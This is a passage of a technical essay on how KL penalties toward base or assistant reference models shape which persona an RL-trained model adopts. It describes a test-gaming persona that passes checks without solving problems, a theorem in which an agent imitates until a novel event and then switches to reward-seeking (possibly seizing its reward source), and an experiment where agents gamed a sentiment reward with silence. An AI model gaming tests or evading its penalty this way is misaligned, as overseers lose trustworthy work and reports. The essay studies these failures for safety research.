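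The bound therefore assumes that the base model can recognise a character and stay with it, but real models sometimes drift. If a base model has a 1% chance of dropping the character at each sentence, the chance that it keeps the character for $n$ sentences is $0.99^n$, and the bound becomes roughly ln(1/$w$) + 0.01$n$. A hundred sentences add one nat, which changes little. A thousand add ten, which is more than the 9.2 nats that ln(1/$w$) contributes for a persona with a weight of 0.01%. For very long answers, the KL penalty against a base reference may therefore be larger than the simple bound implies.

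### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy under the full objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is optimal, solve the formula for ln $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute the result into the objective. The reward cancels, and for each prompt the objective becomes

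$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Their example is a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With a β of 1, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a β of 0.1, the same reward counts ten times, as if ten independent judges had approved the text.

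The formula also gives the optimal weight of each persona. Substituting the mixture for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and collecting the terms for persona $k$ gives

$$w_k^*(x)=\frac{w_k(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_k}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]}{Z(x)}.$$

Each persona's weight is multiplied by the average of exp($r$/β) over its own answers. If two personas' answers earn the same rewards, these factors are equal, so the odds between the personas stay the same as in the reference model for any value of β. For example, if a base model favours a helpful persona over a careless one by three to one, those odds remain, because the penalty preserves the mixture as a whole and gives the helpful persona no special protection.

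The odds between two personas can change even if both earn the same average reward, because the formula exponentiates rewards before averaging them. When β is small, a persona's best answers affect its odds more than its reliability does. If one persona always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, then at a β of 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the erratic persona by 74, and almost always gives the answers on which that persona scores 1.

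### Three personas and a pass/fail check

Suppose a base model answers programming problems as one of three personas. A helpful programmer has a weight of 0.70 and passes the tests 50% of the time. A careless one has a weight of 0.25 and passes 30% of the time. A test-gamer, who writes code to satisfy the tests without solving the problem, has a weight of 0.05 and passes 90% of the time. Overall, the base model passes 47% of the time (0.35 + 0.075 + 0.045).

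As β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on passing. Each persona's new weight is its share of the passing answers, which is 0.35/0.47 = 0.74 for the helpful programmer, 0.075/0.47 = 0.16 for the careless one and 0.045/0.47 = 0.10 for the gamer. The gamer's weight doubles but is still the smallest of the three, and the helpful programmer's weight also rises. Dymetman's formulas show that β need not be very small for the policy to pass nearly every time. In this example, the optimal policy passes 90% of the time at a β of 0.43 and fails about twice in a billion answers at 0.05.

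However, the optimal policy is only slightly better than the alternatives. The table below assumes that no two personas ever write the same answer, which makes each KL penalty as large as possible.

| Policy | Pass rate | KL divergence, in nats | Objective at β = 0.05 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 47% | 0 | 0.470 | 0.4700 |
| Gamer only, as in the reference | 90% | 3.00 | 0.750 | 0.8970 |
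| Optimal mixture | 100% | 0.76 | 0.962 | 0.9992 |
| Helpful only, always passing | 100% | 1.05 | 0.948 | 0.9990 |
| Careless only, always passing | 100% | 2.59 | 0.870 | 0.9974 |
| Gamer only, always passing | 100% | 3.10 | 0.845 | 0.9969 |

A policy that is all gamer and always passes has a divergence only 2.3 nats higher than the optimum's. At a β of 0.001, this lowers the objective by 0.0023. If the optimal mixture failed on one answer in 400, the pure gamer would score higher. Dymetman makes the general point that differences in the objective between policies that always pass vanish as β goes to zero. The optimum is still unique at every positive β, but training favors it more weakly as β shrinks.

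The result also assumes that each persona's pass rate is the same on every problem. A helpful programmer who passes half the time may instead solve the easy half of the problems and fail the rest. If only the gamer ever passes the hard problems, the filtered model is entirely the gamer on those problems, with a KL divergence of 3.1 nats from the mixture.

The other assumption is that training can make each persona pass more often without changing its character. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, analyse a case without this freedom. Their paper concerns strategies, which they define as groups of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They assume that the mix of answers within each strategy stays fixed, so that training can change only the strategies' weights. The optimal weights are then

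$$\nu_k^*=\frac{1}{Z}\,\nu_k^{\text{ref}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_k}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\nu_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the strategy's weight in the reference and $R_k$ is its effective reward. This has the same form as the formula for individual answers, with whole strategies in their place.

Applying the formula to personas instead of strategies, with pass rates as the effective rewards, reverses the outcome of the example. The gamer's advantage over the helpful persona is now 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. At a β of 0.05, that multiplies its odds by $e^8$, or about 3,000, and the gamer ends up with 99.5% of the weight. The helpful persona loses because the formula holds its behaviour fixed, so it keeps giving its failing answers. Real training changes both the persona weights and the behaviour within each persona, so the result should depend on whether it is easier for the model to solve the problems or to change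 character.

### When one persona scores slightly higher

A 0/1 check gives every passing answer the same reward, but many rewards are graded. Reward models return continuous scores, and rule-based rewards often include small bonuses. Huang and colleagues, for instance, gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the required format.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out how much such differences matter. For any two answers, $Z$ cancels when one optimal probability is divided by the other:

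$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

A fixed gap in reward therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If every answer from the gamer scores 0.1 more than every answer from the helpful programmer, a β of 0.01 multiplies the gamer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, raising them from 1:14 to about 1,600:1. At a β of 0.05, the same gap gives a factor of only 7.4, and the helpful programmer remains about twice as likely as the gamer. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$.

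The reward gap needed to reach even odds is β times the logarithm of the initial odds. For the gamer, that gap is 0.13 at β = 0.05 and 0.0026 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula in a small simulation with two groups of good answers. One group scored 0.75, and the other scored 1 but was about seven times less likely under the reference. The formula predicted that the optimal policy would switch to the higher-scoring group at a β of about 0.13, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

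This supports the third premise, provided that β is small. A penalty toward the base model would then do little to stop the policy from shifting to a persona of moderate weight whose answers consistently scored a little higher. Something as minor as a reward model scoring confident wording higher could produce that gap. But if the scores are equal, the same penalty keeps the original odds, so the choice of reference alone does not push the policy toward a new character.

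### Evidence that accumulates across answers

The optimal policy treats each prompt separately. In the pass/fail example, the gamer's weight is 0.10 on both the first prompt and the thousandth, because the reward adjusts the reference only once for each answer.

In the persona selection model, by contrast, successive training examples are evidence about one shared Assistant. If one persona wrote all the answers, each success would multiply the odds of the gamer over the helpful programmer by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Starting from odds of 1:14, five successes would bring the odds past even, and ten would multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or 357, to about 25:1. The gamer would then have 96% of the total weight, compared with 10% when each prompt is separate.

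Neither calculation exactly describes what happens in a neural network. The per-prompt calculation gives the best policy for an unlimited learner that can choose its answer to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same parameters on all prompts, so an update that makes it more like a gamer on one problem can do the same on the next. How closely this resembles Bayesian updating about a shared persona is an empirical question. At a small β, the penalty would do little to reverse a policy's drift toward the gamer, since the penalty on a pure gamer that always passes is only 0.0023 larger than the penalty on the optimal mixture.

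Accumulation can also affect the optimal policy. Suppose one long answer has to pass ten independent checks to earn any reward, and the base model keeps the same persona throughout. Conditioning on success gives the same weights as ten shared successes did, so the optimum is 96% gamer, with a KL divergence of 4.0 nats for the whole answer. A long task with a single final reward can therefore favour a persona that ten short tasks with separate rewards would not.

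### Why few modes survive

In mode collapse, a model loses variety and concentrates on a few kinds of answers, or modes. Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty prevents this. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty changes the target to a distribution that keeps some of the reference's variety.

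If the reference gives every possible output some probability, so does the optimal policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the policy therefore cannot collapse. This does not follow in practice, because an answer whose odds have fallen by a factor of $10^{43}$ still has a positive probability but will never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, at common settings, collapse is the correct solution to the problem developers posed. A weak penalty turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. When answers earn equal reward, the optimum keeps their odds from the reference, so a correct answer that was rare stays rare relative to the common ones, and reducing β doesn't help. Answers with equal reward also keep their reference odds under a forward KL penalty, so switching direction in the three-persona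 example would leave the proportions among passing answers unchanged.

Their remedy is to raise the reward of good answers that the reference rarely gives, until the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. This makes sense when searching for varied molecules or proofs, but it could backfire as a way to preserve a character, because the gamer's passing answers would count as good answers to boost. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reward objective. According to the paper, maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

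Training can also collapse further than the optimum does. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences pass, and the filtered model spreads its probability over all of them. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not represent that distribution. At a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Other policies with the same limitation came much closer to the filtered model but passed less often, and at a small β the objective gave more weight to the pass rate.

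When Dymetman removed the limitation, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, training from the base model still collapsed at small values of β. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the optimum. This toy experiment has only 27 possible sequences, but it shows that the modest 10% weight on the gamer is a property of the ideal solution, which a training run may never reach.

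Larger experiments also find a loss of variety. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, report that training on verifiable rewards reliably raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but often doesn't comparably raise the chance of solving it in several. A policy that mainly shifts probability among answers the reference could already give would show this pattern. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the KL divergence during training and found that raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A stronger penalty kept the policy's answers plausible under the reference but didn't fully restore the kinds of answers the policy had dropped.

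The asymmetry arises because the reverse KL penalty for dropping likely outputs is small, as in the slang example. In the three-persona example, the helpful programmer accounted for 70% of the base model's answers, but dropping it and keeping the other two in proportion adds at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to the KL. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is at most 0.0012.

Huang and colleagues tested five recipes in longer training runs on Qwen and Phi models, including one with a KL penalty and one with the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. Accuracy eventually fell suddenly and sharply under all five. When they prompted the models to use different solution methods, they found that distinct methods had become increasingly inaccessible. Their explanation is that training concentrates the model on one strategy until it no longer has enough methods to solve varied problems. A fixed penalty can't always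 prevent this, because in their formula a large enough reward gap relative to β pushes the optimum arbitrarily close to a single strategy.

The strategies in that paper are ways of solving a problem, such as algebraic manipulation or substitution, and a model can lose most of them without changing its character. The formula also requires that behaviour within each strategy stay fixed, which Huang and colleagues derive only for a limited window of training steps. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to preserve a mixture, but only indirect evidence about personas.

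## Whether training exploits the room a base reference leaves

The bound shows that a policy can move to a persona of moderate prior weight with only a small KL penalty, but not that a training run would find and make such a move. The most direct test is in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). The title is the rule that developers hope a KL penalty enforces, where "I" is a person they trust. The paper proves that the rule can fail when the reference only imitates that person, and it reports an experiment with a real base model.

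### The demonstrator, the imitator and the agent

The argument involves three policies. The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour the developer trusts, at least to avoid certain bad outcomes. The imitator is a model trained to predict the demonstrator, and it serves as the reference. The agent is the policy that reinforcement learning produces. The developer wants the agent to stay close to the demonstrator but can only penalise divergence from the imitator, because nobody knows the probability that a human writer would write a given sentence.

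Training brings the imitator close to the demonstrator only in forward KL. This measure hardly penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to something people never do.

Cohen and colleagues show the consequence with a two-outcome example. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a file without asking, and the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because it deletes a file without asking one time in a hundred and the demonstrator never does. The divergence would still be infinite at any smaller probability above zero. KL divergence differs in this way from ordinary distance, where two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other.

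So far the agent is no worse than the imitator. But if deleting files earns reward, the agent can delete them every time while diverging from the imitator by only 4.6 nats.

A base model can therefore assign some probability to a behaviour for two reasons. People in the training data may have behaved that way, or the data may never have ruled it out. The mixture argument relies on behaviour that is in the data, while Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with behaviour that isn't.

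### What an imitator can't rule out

Their main theorem replaces the base model with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run exactly. It treats every predictive program as a hypothesis, gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ so that simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This imitator observes trusted people's actions for some time before the agent takes over and tries to maximise a reward.

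The theorem concerns the moment when something unprecedented happens. Call this event $E$. The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The variant needs extra code to recognise $E$, calculate the reward and search for good actions. If this takes Δ bits, the variant's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
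3. Before $E$ happens, the original and the variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the odds between them.
4. Every program has such a variant. When $E$ first happens, the variants together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that a reward-seeking agent gives it. An agent that switches to seeking reward at that moment has a divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

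The last step is the ln(1/$w$) bound with $w = 2^{-\Delta}$. The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the function the agent maximises, and $v\,\xi$ is a number that tells the search how much reward is enough. The constant $d$ covers the search routine, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The theorem as printed gives a slightly looser bound than its proof does.)

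The agent can copy the imitator with no divergence until a simple event happens for the first time, and switch then. More training data hardly helps, because Δ depends on the data only through the complexity of the events that are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching time step $T$ is always unprecedented, and there is always a later $T$ with a short description, such as a power of ten. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

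Nobody knows Δ for a real system, and a bounded divergence can still be large. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, about a line of 125 characters, the bound would be 693 nats. That is a lot for one chat answer, given that the divergence typically stayed under 100 nats in Anthropic's early RLHF runs. But spread over a million tokens of continuous work, it is less than a thousandth of a nat per token. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots that start afresh with each conversation.

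The theorem also doesn't show that the agent will do harm. Cohen and colleagues worry about settings where the surest way to earn nearly the maximum reward is to seize control of whatever hands out the reward. A developer there would want the penalty to keep the agent well short of the maximum, and the theorem shows that only a fairly tight limit on lifetime divergence could do that.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

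In the experiment's written conversations, the agent played a teacher and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played a student. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The same Mixtral base model was the reference, so the divergence measured how far the agent's lines differed from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

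The reward is reasonable but imperfect, like many real rewards. Good teachers often have cheerful students, but nobody would want a teacher to put their students' cheerfulness above everything else.

The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore designed the network so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a budget, which they raised gradually from zero during the first half of training. Ziegler and colleagues had instead adjusted β to aim for a target total divergence. Lambert explains that β could change by at most 2% at each update. In theory, each budget corresponds to some value of β, so the experiment is informative about penalties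 too.

The final budgets were 10 nats, enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, and 20 nats, enough for one in 485 million. The team trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe successful optimisation and don't show how reliably training achieves it.

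The agents drifted toward empty exchanges. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty exchanges use very few tokens, so an agent could collect that reward many times before the conversation ended. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents had too small a KL budget to make that switch or to force an empty reply every time, but they used almost all of it to move in the same direction.

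A large part of the divergence came in the first few responses. After several blank turns, Mixtral predicts another, so each further one adds little to the divergence, as in the earlier example of the poet who always rhymes.

The team then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence available per token, the agents gave empty responses about as often as before with the 10-nat budget and more often with the 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than the average per token.

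They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons the more heavily optimised policy won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agents against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agents against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
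| 20-nat agents against 10-nat agents | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Intervals of this width correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison. They reflect chance in the choice of transcripts, but probably not differences between training runs, and only three runs remained at each budget. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge even in 2024, but a weak judge is enough to detect that a teacher has stopped talking.

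The experiment could not measure the agents' divergence from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues argue that it must exceed 10 nats, because it seems implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess about Mixtral's training data and could be wrong, since the web contains blank forms and badly extracted transcripts with no text between the speaker labels. If Mixtral learned silence from those, the agents found a kind of document already in the training data rather than a behaviour the data had failed to rule out. The KL penalty for silence relative to Mixtral is the same under either explanation.

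### From silence to a persona

The experiment supports part of the third premise. A policy with a modest KL budget learned a pattern very unlikely under the base model. It used most of the budget early, to enter the pattern, and needed little more to stay in it. A policy would move to a persona in the same way.

But silence is much simpler than a persona. A persona has traits that show up across many prompts, and the team trained and tested the agents in one conversational setting. A flatterer must also keep finding suitable things to praise, and a base model may drift out of that character, though it doesn't drift out of a run of blank lines. However, flatterers are probably far more common in pretraining data than silent teachers, so entering the character should incur a smaller KL penalty. The experiment can't settle which difference matters more. All the runs also used a base reference,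 so they don't show whether an assistant reference would have kept the teacher talking.

The experiment also matches the theorem only in part. In the theorem, nearly optimal behaviour has a short description because "maximise this reward" is enough to describe it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm this. Silence probably did earn close to the maximum reward, but it would be simple whatever the reward was. They did observe that an imitator is slow to exclude simple behaviour and that reinforcement learning exploits this.

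Solomonoff induction is also a strange stand-in for a language model. It gives some weight to every possible program, whereas a neural network has limited capacity and may give far less weight to a rule like "copy people until $E$, then seek reward". The paper's defence is that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that reason more carefully than today's. The paper also cites the argument of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Both points make the theorem relevant, but neither provides an estimate of Δ for an actual model.

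The agents in the experiment were weak. Each learned a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and the best trick in the game they played was easy to find. The peer-reviewed version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. More capability could push the result either way. A stronger agent would be better at finding behaviour that earns reward with little KL penalty, but a stronger base model would be more confident about what a teacher would never do in familiar situations. The theorem suggests that this confidence would not extend to unfamiliar ones. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models or a run of the same task with an assistant reference.

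Cohen and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that all leading language models are trained with a penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base policy. This is too broad, since many references are fine-tuned models and some runs have no penalty. But a fine-tuned reference is also an imitator, because it learned to predict the answers that contractors wrote. In an unprecedented situation, it too may fail to rule out behaviour that the contractors would never have shown, so the theorem's warning applies to both kinds of reference.

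### What a limit on KL does secure

The reverse KL keeps impossible whatever the reference makes impossible, but a language model makes almost nothing impossible. Outcomes that are merely unlikely can become common, and the budget determines how common. If an outcome has probability $q$ under the reference, a policy with a budget of $b$ nats can raise its probability to at most the largest $P$ that satisfies

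$$P\ln\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-q}\;\le\; b.$$

A budget of 10 nats allows a one-in-a-billion outcome to reach a probability of about 52%, and an outcome with a probability of $10^{-43}$ to reach about 10%. A low probability under the reference is therefore weak protection against an outcome unless that probability is astronomically low or the budget is very small.

Other measures of divergence, such as total variation distance, can be worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability from ordinary answers to one the reference would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those that maximise reward. This holds even when the reference is the demonstrator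 itself, so the problem comes from the measure rather than from errors in imitation.

The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL because it averages the ratio of the two probabilities, then subtracts 1, while KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. A policy that always does what the reference does once in 22,000 tries has a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. A limit that strict would have heavily penalized the agents' silence. It would also prevent a policy from becoming reliably good at anything the reference rarely does well, so it is mainly useful when the reference is already capable.

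In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one commenter suggested that the KL term mostly works at the level of sentences. It would keep the text natural but do little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so a model could still cheat on a task after writing "long beautiful paragraphs". This is an intuition, not a measurement, but it fits the case where Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model to write fluent, obscene text.

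In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour to adversarial images, in which a small change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. As a possible fix, the reader proposed measuring KL at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole text, since a strange policy might look normal token by token but odd in summary. However, if the same imitator supplies both the text and the summaries, the divergence between summaries can never exceed the divergence between the full texts. A separate term for summaries could change how much they count, but it could not detect any divergence missing from the total. To detect more, the developer would need a second model that predicts normal summaries better than the imitator does.

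### A pessimistic reference

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the measure. Their proposal builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator designed to underestimate probabilities. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight, given the data so far, is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all other models at least as likely. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

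Suppose three plausible models assign a flattering reply probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.1%, and assign the remaining probability to a plain reply. An ordinary imitator that weights the models equally flatters 4% of the time, so a policy that always flatters has a divergence of 3.2 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator flatters 0.1% of the time, replies plainly 90% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 9.9%. The same policy has a divergence of 6.9 nats from this imitator. If one of the plausible models assigned flattery zero probability, this divergence would be infinite.

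The guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set, the pessimistic probability of every action is no higher than the true one. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the reference also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This fixes the problem shown by the file-deletion example. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also proves that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/$w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight.

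The main cost is asking for help. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, although they need never stop. The bound itself is enormous. Since α has to be smaller than $w$, it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/$w$.

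A toy example suggests that results in practice can be far better than the bound. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models and an α of $10^{-14}$. If the models started with equal weights, the bound would exceed $10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. But the true demonstrator was one of the half-million models, as the theory requires. No list of models contains an exact description of a real person, and choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight.

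Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities.

They also accept that a pessimistic reference limits what the agent can achieve. The paper offers "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" instead of the best possible. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something the demonstrator couldn't. Another reply was that we can sensibly reward winning a chess game or curing malaria even when we wouldn't have thought of the steps ourselves.

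A related method already runs on real models, though not as a reference for reinforcement learning. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models. At least $s$ of them are assumed to be safe, but which ones is unknown. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. With $s = 1$, the method favours answers in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives them, much as the pessimistic imitator does.

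In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it gave no answer 37% of the time with one round and 0% with four. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. A reference made from the minimum probability across several language models could therefore give almost every long answer a probability too low to use.

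Even a perfect pessimistic reference would not determine which persona a model adopts. Taking the minimum across plausible models removes probability due to uncertainty about the demonstrator, but not probability due to real variety in the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator is everyone who writes online, and every plausible model assigns a 5% probability to an answer coming from a flatterer, the minimum is also 5%, and a policy can still become a flatterer with a divergence of 3 nats. To raise the KL penalty on flattery, the developer would have to train the imitator on demonstrations from people who don't flatter.

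## Whether a post-trained reference holds one persona

Supervised fine-tuning does something close to that, since it makes answers unlike the developer's examples less probable than they were under the base model. The fourth premise is that post-training does this to such an extent that nearly all of the reference's probability is on one persona. The fifth is that a penalty toward such a reference strongly discourages the model from adopting any other persona.

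### What changing the reference adds to the reward

Write $\pi_B$ for a base model and $\pi_A$ for the assistant that developers made from it. For any answer,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_A(y\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_A(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaging over the policy's answers and multiplying by −β gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_A)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_A(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

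A penalty toward the assistant is therefore the same as a penalty toward the base plus a bonus of β ln($\pi_A/\pi_B$) for each answer. The bonus is positive for answers that post-training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. It is a sum over tokens, so some tokens in an answer can raise it while others lower it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses the term "base-favored tokens" for those that lower the bonus, which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does in the same context.

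If the assistant came from reinforcement learning, the bonus is the old reward in another form. Suppose the earlier run had reward $r_1$, penalty weight $\beta_1$ and the base as its reference, and reached the best policy. By the formula for that policy, ln($\pi_A/\pi_B$) equals $r_1/\beta_1-\ln Z_1$, and the bonus becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,r_1(x,y)-\beta\ln Z_1(x).$$

The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the best policy. A new run with the assistant as its reference therefore maximises the new reward plus β/β₁ times the old one. If the reference is the base instead, the run maximises only the new reward, and the earlier training matters only as its starting point.

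How much the old reward counts in the new run depends on the KL weights of the two runs. If the earlier run used a β of 0.1 and the new one uses 0.001, the old reward enters at a hundredth of its original size. The identity is exact however the reference was trained, but reading the bonus as the old reward is approximate, because real assistants also learn from written examples and their training stops short of the best policy.

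If post-training cuts a persona's weight from 1% to one in a million, the upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference of a policy that adopts the persona rises from 4.6 to 13.8 nats.

| β | Maximum penalty, base reference | Maximum penalty, assistant reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

With a 0/1 verifiable reward and a β of 0.001, the persona has to pass about one percentage point more often to make up for the change of reference. The penalty is negligible under either reference at that β. At a β of 0.05, the persona has to pass 46 points more often, and few personas could raise the pass rate that much.

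The choice of reference matters over a narrower range of β than a ten-thousandfold cut suggests. Suppose every answer from the persona scores 0.1 more than any from the assistant. As in the earlier calculation of even odds, the persona dominates the best policy when β times the logarithm of the odds against it is less than 0.1. That happens when β is below 0.022 with the base as reference, and below 0.007 with the assistant as reference. Between these values, the choice of reference determines which persona dominates. At higher β the assistant dominates with either reference, and at lower β the persona does. For a reward gap of 0.01, the range is 0.0007 to 0.0022. The top of the range is always three times the bottom, because switching from the base to the assistant only triples the logarithm of the odds.

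### Whether the extra penalty lasts through an answer

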